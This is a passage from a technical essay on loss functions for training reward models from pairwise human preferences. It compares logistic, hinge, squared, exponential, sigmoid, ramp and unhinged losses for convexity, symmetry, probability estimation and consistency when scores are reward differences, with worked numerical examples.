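Whether the Brier score meets the convexity condition depends on the link. With the linear link 2q - 1, both w and ψ' are constant, so ρ is constant and the condition holds. This gives the squared loss, up to a factor of four. With the log-odds link, ρ(q) is 2q(1 - q), and (1 - q) ρ(q) increases until q reaches 1/3, which violates the condition. This gives the Savage loss, 1 / (1 + exp(z))^2, which is concave at margins below about -0.69. Charoenphakdee and colleagues write it with exp(2z), which halves the link. For p = 0.8, the squared loss is lowest at d = 0.6 and the Savage loss at d = 1.386, and each inverse link returns 0.8. A CPE loss can therefore be non-convex, although the three CPE losses among the seven are all convex.

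With the log-odds link, Reid and Williamson's condition requires any convex loss to give q = 0.9 at least 1.54 times the weight of q = 0.5. The Brier score weights them equally, so it is not convex with this link, while the log loss gives q = 0.9 about 2.8 times as much weight. The required weight grows without limit as q approaches 1. A convex loss with this link must therefore put a lot of weight on the exact probability of near-certain preferences, even though that probability does not affect which response ranks higher.

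Choosing the link so that ψ' = w makes ρ equal to 1, and the loss is then always convex. This is called the canonical link. For the log loss it is the log-odds, so the gradient of the logistic loss is simply the estimated probability minus the true one. The exponential loss does not use its canonical link. Agarwal (2014), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, works out what happens if it does: the margin loss becomes

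sqrt(1 + z^2/4) - z/2.

At z = -5 the slope of this loss is about -0.96, compared with -148 for the ordinary exponential loss. Both losses are built from the same proper loss, so the exponential loss's extreme gradients on badly misordered pairs come from combining that proper loss with the half-log-odds link. By using this loss instead, a developer could keep the proper loss's emphasis on near-certain preferences with gradients no larger than the logistic loss's maximum.

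### How a small excess loss limits the error

Training never reaches the minimum exactly, so it matters how wrong the probability can be when the loss is nearly minimal. Let x be the excess loss on a pair, the amount by which C(d) exceeds its lowest possible value. Agarwal calls a loss λ-strongly proper if

x ≥ (λ/2)(p - q)^2

for all p and q. The constant λ is 4 for the logistic and exponential losses and 8 for the squared loss. The error in the probability is therefore at most the square root of x/2 for the first two, and half the square root of x for the squared loss. With x = 0.005, these limits are 5 and about 3.5 percentage points. The squared loss's apparent advantage is a matter of units, since halving the loss would halve its constant to 4 and leave the minimiser unchanged.

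The same limits apply to the root-mean-square error over many pairs if x is the average excess loss. They are fairly tight for pairs with a modest majority. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, the error is 10 points, and the excess logistic loss of 0.0257 gives a bound of 11 points. If p = 0.99 and q = 0.89, the error is again 10 points, but the bound is 20.

However, a probability estimate can be accurate even when the score is not. If p = 0.99 and the model estimates 0.999, the error is less than one percentage point and the excess logistic loss is only 0.014, but the reward difference is 6.9 when it should be 4.6. This error would hardly affect an estimate of the raters' agreement, but it can affect policy training, which uses the reward difference itself.

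Mey and Loog connect these bounds to the size of the dataset. Suppose learning theory guarantees, with high probability over the draw of the training data, that the average excess logistic loss is at most B. Then the share of pairs whose probability is wrong by more than ε is at most B / (2ε^2). If B is 0.001, at most 5% of pairs have an error above 10 percentage points. B typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n^a, where n is the number of labels and a is between 1/2 and 1. Halving ε for the same share of pairs requires B to fall by a factor of four, which takes 4 times as many labels if a is 1 and 16 times as many if a is 1/2.

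### When the model can't express the true probabilities

This guarantee needs an assumption about the model. Mey and Loog prove that minimising the risk recovers p on essentially every input if and only if some setting of the model gives the true probabilities after the inverse link. If no setting does, even with more data, training only approaches the closest estimate available, and each loss has its own measure of closeness. Reward models are restricted in this respect because their score must be a difference of two rewards.

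For example, suppose the reward is a weight times one feature, and the feature is larger for a1 than for the other response by 1 in half of the pairs and by 2 in the other half. In both groups, 90% of raters prefer a1. The model can't fit both groups, because they need the same nonzero score and the second group's score is always twice the first's. Minimising the logistic loss gives estimated preference probabilities of about 0.81 and 0.95, and minimising the exponential loss gives about 0.79 and 0.93. Both losses use links proportional to the log-odds, so the model can express the same probabilities with either. The exponential loss gives a larger error on the first group and less overconfidence on the second, in line with its greater weight on extreme probabilities.

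Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, uses this dependence to design losses. He starts from the errors that matter in an application and derives the loss that penalises them. His application is estimating the ratio of two probability densities, which corresponds to the odds p / (1 - p), and his losses favour accuracy where the ratio is large. They improved average performance across 484 tasks in which a model had to adapt to data from a new source. Only part of the method carries over to preferences. The order of a pair is arbitrary, and odds of 4 for a1 over a2 are odds of 1/4 for a2 over a1, so a preference loss can't favour accuracy at large odds over accuracy at small ones. It can still favour accuracy on near-certain preferences over accuracy on close ones, or the reverse.

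The squared loss's inverse link gives a probability only for scores between -1 and 1. A common remedy is to truncate, treating any score above 1 as p = 1 and any score below -1 as p = 0. Mey and Loog show that this can fail even if the truncated model could represent every probability exactly. The same failure can happen in a one-feature reward model. Suppose a feature difference of 1 goes with p = 0.6 and a difference of 10 with p = 1, in equal numbers of pairs. A weight of 0.2 gives scores of 0.2 and 2, which truncate to the right probabilities. But the squared loss penalises the score of 2 for exceeding 1, so training reduces the weight to about 0.10, and the estimate for a difference of 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.55.

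The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 - z)^2, avoids this. It equals the squared loss up to z = 1 and is zero beyond that, so it doesn't penalise the overshoot, and fitting with it gives the weight of 0.2. Mey and Loog consider it better than the squared loss for estimating probabilities. It would be easy to use in a reward model, though it isn't one of the seven losses here.

### What a preference probability is used for

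The most direct use of these probabilities is to check the model. A reward model is calibrated if raters choose a1 in about 80% of the pairs to which it assigns a probability of 0.8. A developer can test this with one label per pair, by grouping held-out pairs with similar estimates and counting how often a1 wins in each group. If a1 wins 70% of the time in the group with estimates near 0.9, the model is overconfident. Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this, because multiplying every reward by ten changes the probabilities but not which response scores higher. Calibration alone isn't sufficient either, because a model that assigns 0.5 to every pair is calibrated if the responses in each pair are randomly ordered.

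Probabilities also help decide when a model should not choose. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong choice and 0.3 for asking a person. When p is above one half, choosing the likelier winner has an expected penalty of 1 - p, so the model should choose that winner only if p is above 0.7. Likewise, it should make the opposite choice only if p is below 0.3. It would decide the pair with p = 0.8 and refer the pair with p = 0.6 to a person. The cutoff is a reward difference of 0.85 on the logistic scale and 0.4 on the squared scale. An ideal hinge-trained model gives both pairs a score of 1, so no cutoff can separate them. Charoenphakdee and colleagues say symmetric losses are a poor fit for this kind of task, which is called learning with a reject option.

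Raters also sometimes abstain, for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a poll on two candidates for a conference's keynote talk whose profiles are so different that voters decline to compare them. If an interface forces a choice, the labels may split evenly, as they would between two nearly identical candidates. An estimate near one half could therefore reflect either case. The natural remedy would be to record abstentions separately.

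Mey and Loog mention active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. For preferences, this would mean sending pairs with estimates near one half to more raters. That helps if the model is unsure because it has seen too few similar pairs. But if raters are evenly divided, the estimate will stay near one half no matter how many labels the developer collects.

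A developer could also use the estimates to filter or reweight the training data, for example by discarding labels to which the model assigns a low probability. Some of these labels will be mistakes, but many may not be. If 90% of raters prefer the first response in each of 1,000 pairs, about 100 labels will favour the second response even if no rater makes a mistake. Discarding those labels would make the preference look unanimous, and the logistic loss would then push the reward differences for these pairs toward infinity.

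## Which losses are symmetric, and can one loss have all three properties?

When two raters disagree about the same pair of responses, the margin is d under one label and -d under the other, so their labels add l(d) + l(-d) to the total loss. For a symmetric loss this sum is a constant K, so the pair has no influence on training. With the logistic, squared and exponential losses, the disagreement pulls the reward difference toward zero.

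| Loss | l(z) + l(-z) | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(2 + exp(z) + exp(-z)) | 1.39 | 1.63 | 3.10 |
| Hinge | 2 for z from -1 to 1, rising outside | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Squared | 2 + 2z^2 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Exponential | exp(z) + exp(-z) | 2 | 3.09 | 20.14 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unhinged | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ramp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the sigmoid loss, l(-z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z)), which equals exp(z) / (1 + exp(z)). Adding l(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(z)) gives 1. For the ramp loss, the sum between -1 and 1 is (1/2 - z/2) + (1/2 + z/2) = 1, and outside that range one term is 0 and the other is 1. For the unhinged loss, the sum is (1 - z) + (1 + z) = 2. (Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, print this sum as 0, but their own formulas give 2. Their proofs work for any constant.)

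The hinge loss is symmetric only for margins between -1 and 1, where it coincides with the unhinged loss. As long as every reward difference stays in that range, training is the same with either loss. This is probably common early in DPO-style training, where a small β keeps the margins small.

Any loss that is differentiable at zero is nearly symmetric close to zero, because its tangent line there is symmetric. For small z, the logistic losses at z and -z add up to about 1.386 + z^2/4, so the sum rises by only 0.0025 between z = 0 and z = 0.1. Van Rooyen and colleagues use this to show that the usual smooth convex losses lead to almost the same classifier as the unhinged loss when the model is linear and the penalty on its weights is strong enough.

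A differentiable symmetric loss has equal slopes at z and -z, so a pair that the model misorders by 5 has as much influence as one that it orders correctly by 5. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) explains the two ways to achieve this. The sigmoid and ramp losses reduce the influence of badly misordered pairs, while the unhinged loss maintains the influence of correctly ordered pairs.

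Any continuous random variable whose distribution is symmetric about zero gives a symmetric loss of the first kind, where l(z) is the probability that the variable exceeds z. A uniform distribution from -1 to 1 gives the ramp loss, a logistic distribution gives the sigmoid loss, and a normal distribution gives the probit loss.

The word "symmetric" has several other meanings in this literature. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021) cites Reid and Williamson and a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues for different definitions. Nishimori and colleagues call a scoring function symmetric if swapping the two responses reverses its sign, which is true of every reward difference. A loss can also be called symmetric if it treats the two labels alike, and all seven losses do because they depend only on the margin. Symmetric cross-entropy,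 a loss used in image classification, does not satisfy the symmetry condition used here.

### A convex symmetric loss is a straight line

Rearranging the definition gives l(z) = K - l(-z). Suppose that l is convex. Reflecting a convex graph left to right leaves it convex, so l(-z) is also a convex function of z. Subtracting a convex function from a constant gives a concave function, so l is concave as well as convex. A line segment between two points on its graph then passes neither below the graph nor above it, so the graph must be a straight line:

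l(z) = K/2 - cz.

If c is zero, the loss is constant and the model learns nothing. If c is negative, the loss favours wrong predictions. If c is positive, it is the unhinged loss up to scale and shift, so the unhinged loss is the only useful loss that is both convex and symmetric.

A symmetric loss that is bounded below can't be convex unless it is constant, because a sloping line has no lower bound. It must also be bounded above, because K - l(-z) can't exceed K minus the lower bound. So a nonnegative symmetric loss stays between 0 and K, and if it never increases, it has to level off at both ends. Any such loss therefore has weak gradients on badly misordered pairs, as the sigmoid and ramp losses do.

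The unhinged loss avoids weak gradients, but works only with a limit on the scores. If a developer trains only a final linear layer and limits the length of its weight vector to R, the solution is the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses, scaled to length R. Changing R changes the size of the rewards but not their order, but in RLHF, doubling R has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

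### No symmetric loss is a CPE loss

The proof uses the earlier formula for the conditional risk of a symmetric loss,

C(d) = (2p - 1) l(d) + (1 - p)K.

The second term doesn't depend on d. If p is above one half, 2p - 1 is positive, so the scores that minimise C are exactly those that minimise l, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. If p is below one half, the same scores with the opposite sign minimise C. If p is exactly one half, C equals K/2 for every d. The minimiser depends only on whether p is above or below one half, so no function of the score can recover p.

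Charoenphakdee and colleagues write the minimiser as M sign(2p - 1), where M is any margin at which l is lowest. If l has no minimum, M is infinite. The three symmetric losses behave as follows:

- With the sigmoid loss, C is 0.4 + 0.2 l(d) for p = 0.6 and 0.1 + 0.8 l(d) for p = 0.9. Both keep falling as d goes to infinity, toward 0.4 and 0.1. The lowest possible risk depends on p, but the direction in which d must go does not.
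- With the ramp loss, every d of at least 1 minimises C, for any p above one half.
- With the unhinged loss, C(d) = 1 - (2p - 1)d, which has no minimum. If the score must lie between -B and B, the minimiser is B when p is above one half and -B when it is below.

Real training stops early, and p affects how quickly the score moves. The slope of C is 2p - 1 times the slope of l, so the score of a pair with p = 0.9 initially moves four times as fast as that of a pair with p = 0.6. If training adjusts each d directly from zero with the unhinged loss, the scores stay in a four-to-one ratio throughout. A developer could then compute p from the score, the step size and the number of steps. But this works only because training stopped early, and it fails when pairs share weights or appear in different numbers of batches.

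### The eight combinations

Each property can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Six of them exist.

| Convex | Symmetric | CPE | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None, because a symmetric loss is never a CPE loss |
| Yes | Yes | No | Unhinged only, up to scale and shift |
| Yes | No | Yes | Logistic, squared, exponential |
| Yes | No | No | Hinge |
| No | Yes | Yes | None, because a symmetric loss is never a CPE loss |
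| No | Yes | No | Sigmoid, ramp |
| No | No | Yes | Savage, tangent |
| No | No | No | Hinge with a ceiling of 3 |

No loss can have all three properties, and giving up convexity doesn't help, because symmetry and probability estimation are incompatible on their own.

None of the seven losses fits the last two rows, so those rows need other examples. The tangent loss, (2 arctan(z) - 1)^2, is the squared loss applied to 2 arctan(z) instead of z. Its minimiser d therefore satisfies 2 arctan(d) = 2p - 1, so the probability is p = arctan(d) + 1/2.

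For the final row, take the hinge loss and stop it from rising above 3. The result is bounded, so it isn't convex. Its sum l(z) + l(-z) is 2 at z = 0 and 3 at z = 3, so it isn't symmetric. Its conditional risk is lowest at d = 1 for every p between one half and 1, so it isn't a CPE loss. It is still classification-calibrated. (With a ceiling of 2, it would be twice the ramp loss and therefore symmetric.)

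### From a small excess risk to few errors

The earlier test for whether a symmetric loss is classification-calibrated is sufficient but not necessary. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also prove that a symmetric loss is calibrated exactly when its infimum over positive margins is below its infimum over zero and negative margins. This follows from the formula for C.

The condition doesn't require the loss to be differentiable at zero. It also rules out some losses that would pass a test based only on the slope there. For example, the loss 1 - sin(z) is symmetric and has a slope of -1 at zero, but it reaches its minimum of 0 at both z = π/2 and z = -3π/2, so minimising it could put a pair in either order.

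The difference between the two lowest values also determines how many errors a nearly minimal risk allows. Call this difference G. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that

excess error ≤ excess risk / G,

where the excess error is the error rate minus the lowest error rate that any scores could achieve, and the excess risk is the corresponding difference for the surrogate loss.

If a pair has p above one half and the model puts it in the wrong order, the model is wrong about a new label with probability p instead of 1 - p, so the excess error on this pair is 2p - 1. The excess conditional risk is 2p - 1 times the amount by which l(d) exceeds its lowest value. Since d is zero or negative, that amount is at least G, so the excess error is at most the excess conditional risk divided by G. Averaging over pairs gives the bound for the dataset.

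The sigmoid and ramp losses are at least 1/2 when the margin is zero or negative. As the margin increases above zero, the sigmoid loss approaches 0 and the ramp loss reaches it. So G is 1/2, and the excess error is at most twice the excess risk. If the excess risk is 0.01, the error rate is at most 2 percentage points above the best achievable. For the unhinged loss with scores between -B and B, G is B. Without a limit on the scores, the lowest risk is minus infinity and the bound is useless.

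With the same excess risk, the square-root bound for the logistic loss allows an excess error of up to 14 percentage points. The difference comes from close preferences. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a1 and the model gives both responses the same reward, which counts as an error. The excess error is 0.1, but the excess logistic risk is only 0.005, while the excess sigmoid risk is 0.05. A model can therefore have a small excess logistic risk and still make many errors on close pairs, though these errors matter least to raters.

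A linear bound doesn't require symmetry, since the hinge loss has one with a constant of 1. A linear bound also isn't always informative. If p = 0.9 and d = 1 for every pair, all the pairs are in the right order, so the excess error is zero. But the excess sigmoid risk is 0.215, so the bound allows an excess error of up to 43 percentage points. The ramp loss reaches its minimum at d = 1, so its bound is zero.

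### The barrier hinge loss

One compromise is to use a convex loss that is symmetric over a limited range, and to discourage scores outside that range. The hinge loss does the first but not the second, because a pair that the model orders correctly by a large margin has no gradient to bring it back. Charoenphakdee and colleagues propose the barrier hinge loss instead:

l(z) = max(-b(r + z) + r, b(z - r), r - z),

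with b greater than 1 and r greater than 0.

Between -r and r, the barrier hinge loss is r - z, a shifted unhinged loss, so l(z) + l(-z) = 2r. Above r, the loss rises with slope b. Below z = -br/(b - 1), which is slightly less than -r, it rises at the same rate as z decreases. With r = 1 and b = 10, a margin of 2 has a loss of 10 and a margin of -2 has a loss of 11. The hinge loss at those margins is 0 and 3. The barrier hinge loss thus penalises a large reward difference almost equally whether the model is right or wrong.

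The loss is the largest of three straight lines, so it is convex. It is never negative, and its slope at zero is -1, so it is classification-calibrated. The uniqueness result for the unhinged loss doesn't apply to it because it isn't symmetric everywhere. In effect, it is an unhinged loss with a built-in soft limit on the scores. Charoenphakdee and colleagues used r = 50 and b = 200 on every dataset, so the loss is exactly linear over a wide range.

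The barrier hinge loss doesn't help with probability estimation, because its conditional risk is lowest at d = r for every p above one half. It therefore belongs in the same row of the table as the hinge loss.

### Making any loss symmetric

Another approach starts with an ordinary loss and removes the part that isn't symmetric. Lemire Paquin and colleagues do this for problems with any number of classes by subtracting the average loss over all possible labels. With two classes, this leaves

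(l(z) - l(-z)) / 2,

which is the odd part of the loss. The part they remove, (l(z) + l(-z)) / 2, is the same for both labels.

They prove that this is the only way to split a loss into a symmetric part and a part that ignores the label, apart from moving a constant from one to the other. If there were two such splits, the difference between their symmetric parts would be both symmetric and independent of the label. Its values for the two labels would then be equal and add up to a constant, so it would be constant.

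For the logistic loss, the odd part is -z/2. For the squared loss, it is -2z. Both are the unhinged loss up to scale and shift, so these two losses differ in an important way only in the part that ignores the label. The conditional risk shows what that part does. If o is the odd part of a loss and e is the part that ignores the label, then

C(d) = (2p - 1) o(d) + e(d).

The first term pushes d in the direction that most raters prefer, with a strength that depends on p. For the squared loss, e(d) = 1 + d^2 pulls d back toward zero, and the two terms balance at d = 2p - 1. For the logistic loss, they balance at the log-odds. Making either loss symmetric removes the pull from e, so nothing limits d and its final value no longer depends on p. The loss then can't be used to estimate probabilities.

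The slope of the odd part is the average of the original slopes at z and -z. For the logistic loss, this average is -1/2 everywhere. For the exponential loss, it is about -74 at both z = -5 and z = 5. This symmetric version of the exponential loss isn't convex, and it gives enormous influence to pairs that the model already orders correctly. Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that making a two-class loss symmetric never increases its steepest slope, but this doesn't limit the new slopes when the original slopes are unbounded.

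An older method divides instead of subtracting, using l(z) / (l(z) + l(-z)), which always sums to 1 over the two labels. Applied to the exponential loss, it gives 1 / (1 + exp(2z)), which is the sigmoid loss with the margin doubled. Subtracting and dividing can therefore turn the same loss into very different symmetric losses. Lemire Paquin and colleagues note that models trained with losses made by division often underfit, meaning that they fail to learn even the correct labels well.

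In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) arrive at the subtraction method separately. They subtract the average loss over the other labels only, which for two classes gives l(z) - l(-z), or twice the odd part of l. They also study a weaker condition, confusingly called asymmetry, which every useful symmetric loss satisfies. Under this condition, the best prediction when one label has a majority is the same as when that label is unanimous. More losses meet this condition, but p = 0.6 and p = 1 still have the same minimiser, so these losses can't be used to estimate probabilities either.

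Lemire Paquin and colleagues extend the uniqueness result for the unhinged loss to more than two classes, under the extra assumption that renaming the classes leaves the loss unchanged. This assumption is natural for image categories, but less so for preference data with a third label for ties, since a tie isn't interchangeable with a win.

They also propose a loss with an adjustable balance between the two kinds of symmetric loss. For two classes it is

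(1 - α)(-z/2) + 2α / (1 + exp(z)),

which is the unhinged loss at α = 0 and the sigmoid loss at α = 1, up to scale and shift. Every value of α gives a symmetric loss with a slope of -1/2 at zero. At α = 0.5, a pair at z = -5 has about half the influence of an undecided pair, compared with the same influence under the unhinged loss and 1/38 under the sigmoid loss. A developer can therefore choose how much badly misordered pairs count without giving up symmetry. For any α below 1 the loss has no lower bound, and above 1 it pushes large margins of either sign in the wrong direction, so the scores need a limit. Lemire Paquin and colleagues impose one by rescaling the model's vector of scores to a fixed length.

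## Do the properties survive when the score is a difference of two rewards?

The results so far mostly assume that each pair of responses can be scored independently, but reward differences must add up: d(A, C) = d(A, B) + d(B, C). Ten responses form 45 pairs but have only nine independent reward differences. The best score for one pair may therefore conflict with the best scores for others.

Convexity and symmetry are properties of the loss function, so requiring the score to be a difference of two rewards doesn't affect them. Classification calibration and probability estimation may not survive, because they describe the score that minimises the conditional risk on a single pair, and a reward model may be unable to produce that score on every pair at once.

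### A theorem about ranking and its missing step

Nishimori and colleagues call a learned reward rank-preserving if it scores one response strictly higher than another whenever the true reward does. They assume that most raters prefer a1 to a2 exactly when a1 has the higher true reward, and that every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data. They conclude that the reward with the lowest risk under any classification-calibrated loss is rank-preserving. All seven losses are classification-calibrated, so the theorem would cover them.

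The proof considers a sequence of rewards whose risk approaches the lowest value that any reward can achieve. It then applies a theorem by Bartlett and colleagues, under which the error rate approaches its lowest value whenever the surrogate risk does. But in that theorem the lowest value is taken over all scoring functions g(a1, a2), including those that no reward could produce. The step is valid only if rewards can do as well as unrestricted scores, which means approaching the minimum of the conditional risk on every pair simultaneously, and for some of the seven losses they can't.

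### Earlier results on AUC

This problem had already come up in research on ranking. A spam filter gives each message a score, and its AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random spam message scores higher than a random legitimate one. A developer can train the filter by minimising a surrogate loss on the difference between two messages' scores, as with a reward model. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, call a loss consistent with AUC if minimising the surrogate risk always maximises the AUC. They prove that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for consistency. The logistic and exponential losses are consistent, but the hinge loss isn't.

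Their setting is a Bradley-Terry model with unusual weights on the pairs. Let η be the probability that one message is spam and η' the probability that another is. The chance that only the first is spam is η(1 - η'), and the chance that only the second is spam is η'(1 - η). Given that exactly one of them is spam, the odds that it is the first are

[η / (1 - η)] / [η' / (1 - η')].

If two messages are independently spam with probabilities η and η', and exactly one of them is spam, the odds that it is the first are η(1 - η') / (η'(1 - η)). These are Bradley-Terry odds with strengths η / (1 - η) and η' / (1 - η'), so the true reward of a message is log(η / (1 - η)). Each pair's weight is proportional to η(1 - η') + η'(1 - η), the probability that exactly one of the two messages is spam.

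The negative result about the hinge loss therefore applies to reward models too. Gao and Zhou give conditions under which the hinge loss fails on three examples, and the values η = 0.5, 0.55 and 0.7 satisfy them. The scores that minimize the hinge risk are equal for the first two examples and higher by 1 for the third. If we treat the examples as responses, 55% of raters prefer the second to the first, so the equal scores are wrong. The preferences meet both of Nishimori and colleagues' assumptions and the loss is calibrated, so this is a counterexample to their theorem as stated.

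The logistic and exponential losses avoid the problem because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for A against C are the log-odds for A against B plus those for B against C. On a single pair, the logistic loss is lowest when the score equals the log-odds, and the exponential loss when it equals half the log-odds. Both of these values add up as reward differences must, so Gao and Zhou can give each item a single score that minimizes the loss on every pair.

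They also prove consistency for any convex, differentiable loss that never increases and has a negative slope at zero, even if no set of rewards minimizes the loss on every pair at once. To see why, suppose A is better than B, raters compare all pairs equally often, and the model gives A and B the same reward. Both then have the same reward difference from every other response, but A wins more often, so the loss pushes A's reward upward more strongly than B's. At a minimum both pushes would be zero, so the tie can't be a minimum. This argument doesn't apply to the hinge loss because its slope jumps at z = 1. If the rewards of A and B are both exactly 1 above C's, the jump means the tie can be a minimum.

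Gao and Zhou restore consistency by replacing the corner of the hinge loss with a smooth curve between 1 - ε and 1 + ε. Their theorem applies for any positive ε. The unmodified hinge loss is also consistent when every η is 0 or 1. The corresponding condition for a reward model is that raters are unanimous on every pair and their preferences contain no cycle. Rewards spaced at least 1 apart then have zero hinge loss.

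### Three responses under seven losses

The following calculation does not come from any of the papers. Suppose raters compare each pair of three responses, A, B and C, equally often, and 55% prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 69.4% prefer A to C. These percentages fit a Bradley-Terry model with a true reward gap of 0.201 between A and B and 0.619 between B and C. Each response's reward is a free parameter, and training minimises the sum of the three conditional risks.

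| Loss | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.201 | 0.619 | Correct |
| Exponential | 0.100 | 0.310 | Correct |
| Squared | 0.096 | 0.296 | Correct |
| Hinge | 0 | 1 | A and B tie |
| Sigmoid | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Correct |
| Ramp | Any value of at least 1 | Any value of at least 1 | Correct |
| Unhinged | No minimum | No minimum | Undetermined |

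For any single pair, the conditional risk of the hinge loss is lowest when the better response leads by 1. But the three pairs among A, B and C can't all have a lead of 1, because if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. Increasing a pair's lead lowers its risk at a rate of 2p - 1 until the lead reaches 1, then raises it at a rate of 1 - p. The rate 2p - 1 is 0.1 for A and B, 0.3 for B and C, and 0.388 for A and C.

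When the rewards of A and B are equal and 1 above C's, the total risk is 2.312. Raising A's reward would lower the risk on the pair A and B at a rate of 0.1, but raise the risk on A and C at a rate of 0.306. Lowering B's reward would also lower the risk on A and B at a rate of 0.1, but raise the risk on B and C at a rate of 0.3. Every other small change also increases the total. Since the total is convex, this is the only minimum. The true gaps give a higher total, about 2.476.

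A and B tie only when the preference between them is close. If the share of raters who prefer B to C stays at 65% and the preferences still fit the Bradley-Terry model, the tie persists until about 62% prefer A to B. Above that point, the gap jumps from 0 to 1. The hinge loss therefore gives A and B equal rewards when the majority is narrow and a standard gap when it is larger.

Rounding the hinge loss's corner with ε = 0.1 gives the right order, but A leads B by only about 0.08, and with ε = 0.01 by only about 0.008. A loss can therefore be consistent in theory and still require a reward model to fit its rewards to within a few thousandths.

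The ramp loss can reach every pair's minimum at once, and the sigmoid loss can approach it. The ramp loss reaches it whenever each response's reward is at least 1 above the next. Gaps of 1 and 1 give the same total risk as gaps of 5 and 30, so the loss determines neither the scale of the rewards nor the relative size of the gaps. With the sigmoid loss, all the gaps must grow toward infinity, but they can do so at different rates. Neither loss needs the Bradley-Terry model to give the right order, as long as the majority preferences contain no cycle and raters compare every pair. Nishimori and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for both losses they used to train language models.

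For AUC, Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that calibration isn't enough for a symmetric loss either. For example, a symmetric loss that is lowest only at a margin of 1 can't reach its minimum on all three pairs. They then state that every symmetric loss that never increases and has a negative slope at zero is consistent with AUC. The unhinged loss meets these conditions but is an exception unless the scores are bounded. In the three-response example, its total risk is 3 − 0.488(A − B) − 0.688(B − C), where each letter stands for that response's score. If B scores t above A and 2t above C, the risk falls without limit as t grows, although A and B are in the wrong order.

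The ramp loss also needs a range of rewards wide enough for its gaps, which is at least n - 1 for ranking n responses. In DPO-style training with β = 0.1, a reward difference of 2 between the best and worst of three responses changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of about 485 million. A policy that stays closer to the reference keeps its margins between -1 and 1, where the ramp loss is half the unhinged loss. The behavior of the unhinged loss with limited rewards is therefore relevant to the ramp loss too.

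### When a loss recovers the true rewards

Nishimori and colleagues suggest that CPE losses, including the squared loss, allow exact reward recovery if the relation between rewards and probabilities is known. This is true if every pair can have its own score, because a developer could then read each p from its score and convert it to a Bradley-Terry reward difference. When the score is a difference of two rewards, it is true only if the scores that minimise each pair's risk are additive, meaning that the scores for A over B and B over C sum to the score for A over C.

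Suppose A's true reward is 2 above B's, and B's is 2 above C's. The probability that a rater prefers the higher-reward response is then 0.881 for each neighbouring pair and 0.982 for A against C. When each pair is fitted separately, the squared loss is lowest at a gap of 2p - 1, which gives 0.762, 0.762 and 0.964. But the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.523. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the total loss is lowest with a gap of 0.575 between neighbours and 1.150 between A and C.

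The squared loss's inverse link, (d + 1) / 2, turns these into 0.788 and 1.075. The first is too low, and the second exceeds 1, so it can't be a probability. More data wouldn't help, because these values come from the exact minimum of the expected loss. The squared loss does better when preferences are nearly even, because 2p - 1 is then approximately half the true reward difference. In the earlier example, its gaps of 0.096 and 0.296 were close to half the true ones.

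A CPE loss recovers Bradley-Terry rewards only if its link is a constant times the log-odds. Let h(Δ) be the score that minimises the conditional risk on a pair whose true reward difference is Δ. For every pair to reach its minimum, h(Δ1 + Δ2) must equal h(Δ1) + h(Δ2) for all true gaps Δ1 and Δ2. Any continuous such function has the form h(Δ) = cΔ for some constant c, and Δ is the log-odds under Bradley-Terry.

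The logistic loss meets this condition with c = 1 and the exponential loss with c = 1/2. A developer who uses the exponential loss must double the fitted differences to recover the true ones. The Savage loss also meets the condition, but it isn't convex, so training might not find the minimum. All three losses recover the rewards only up to a constant added to all of them.

The convex loss sqrt(1 + z^2/4) - z/2, which uses the same proper loss as the exponential loss but has gentler gradients, fails the condition. Its minimiser on a single pair is exp(Δ/2) - exp(-Δ/2). If the true gap between neighbouring rewards is 2, the minimiser is 2.35 for each neighbouring pair and 7.25 for the outer pair. Changing the link to make the gradients gentler therefore means the loss no longer recovers the rewards exactly, though it still meets Gao and Zhou's conditions for ranking.

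A CPE loss recovers the true rewards when its link matches how people actually choose, so the Bradley-Terry assumption matters as much as the loss. If preference probabilities instead rose linearly with the true reward difference, so that p = (1 + Δ) / 2, the squared loss would recover the rewards exactly and the logistic loss wouldn't.

### The unhinged loss and Borda scores

With the unhinged loss, the result depends on how a developer limits the rewards. The next two derivations are also new. Give each response a free reward r(i), let n(i, j) be the number of comparisons between i and j, and let p(i, j) be the probability that i wins. Adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared rewards to the total expected loss gives a unique minimum,

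r(i) = (1/λ) × the sum over j of n(i, j)(2p(i, j) - 1).

This sum is the response's Borda score, which measures how much more often it wins than loses. The penalty only sets the scale. In the three-response example, with one comparison per pair, the Borda scores are 0.488 for A, 0.2 for B and -0.688 for C. The order is correct, and the gaps between scores are exactly three times those given by the squared loss.

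The score is a sum, so a response can gain from frequent comparisons with a weak opponent. Suppose raters compare B with C three times as often as they compare the other pairs. B's score rises to 0.8 while A's stays at 0.488, so B ranks above A, even though most raters prefer A to both of the others. Comparing B with C twice as often is enough to put B narrowly ahead. The same change does not affect the logistic and exponential solutions, because the true rewards minimise the risk on every pair. The squared loss also keeps the right order here, with gaps of about 0.095 and 0.298.

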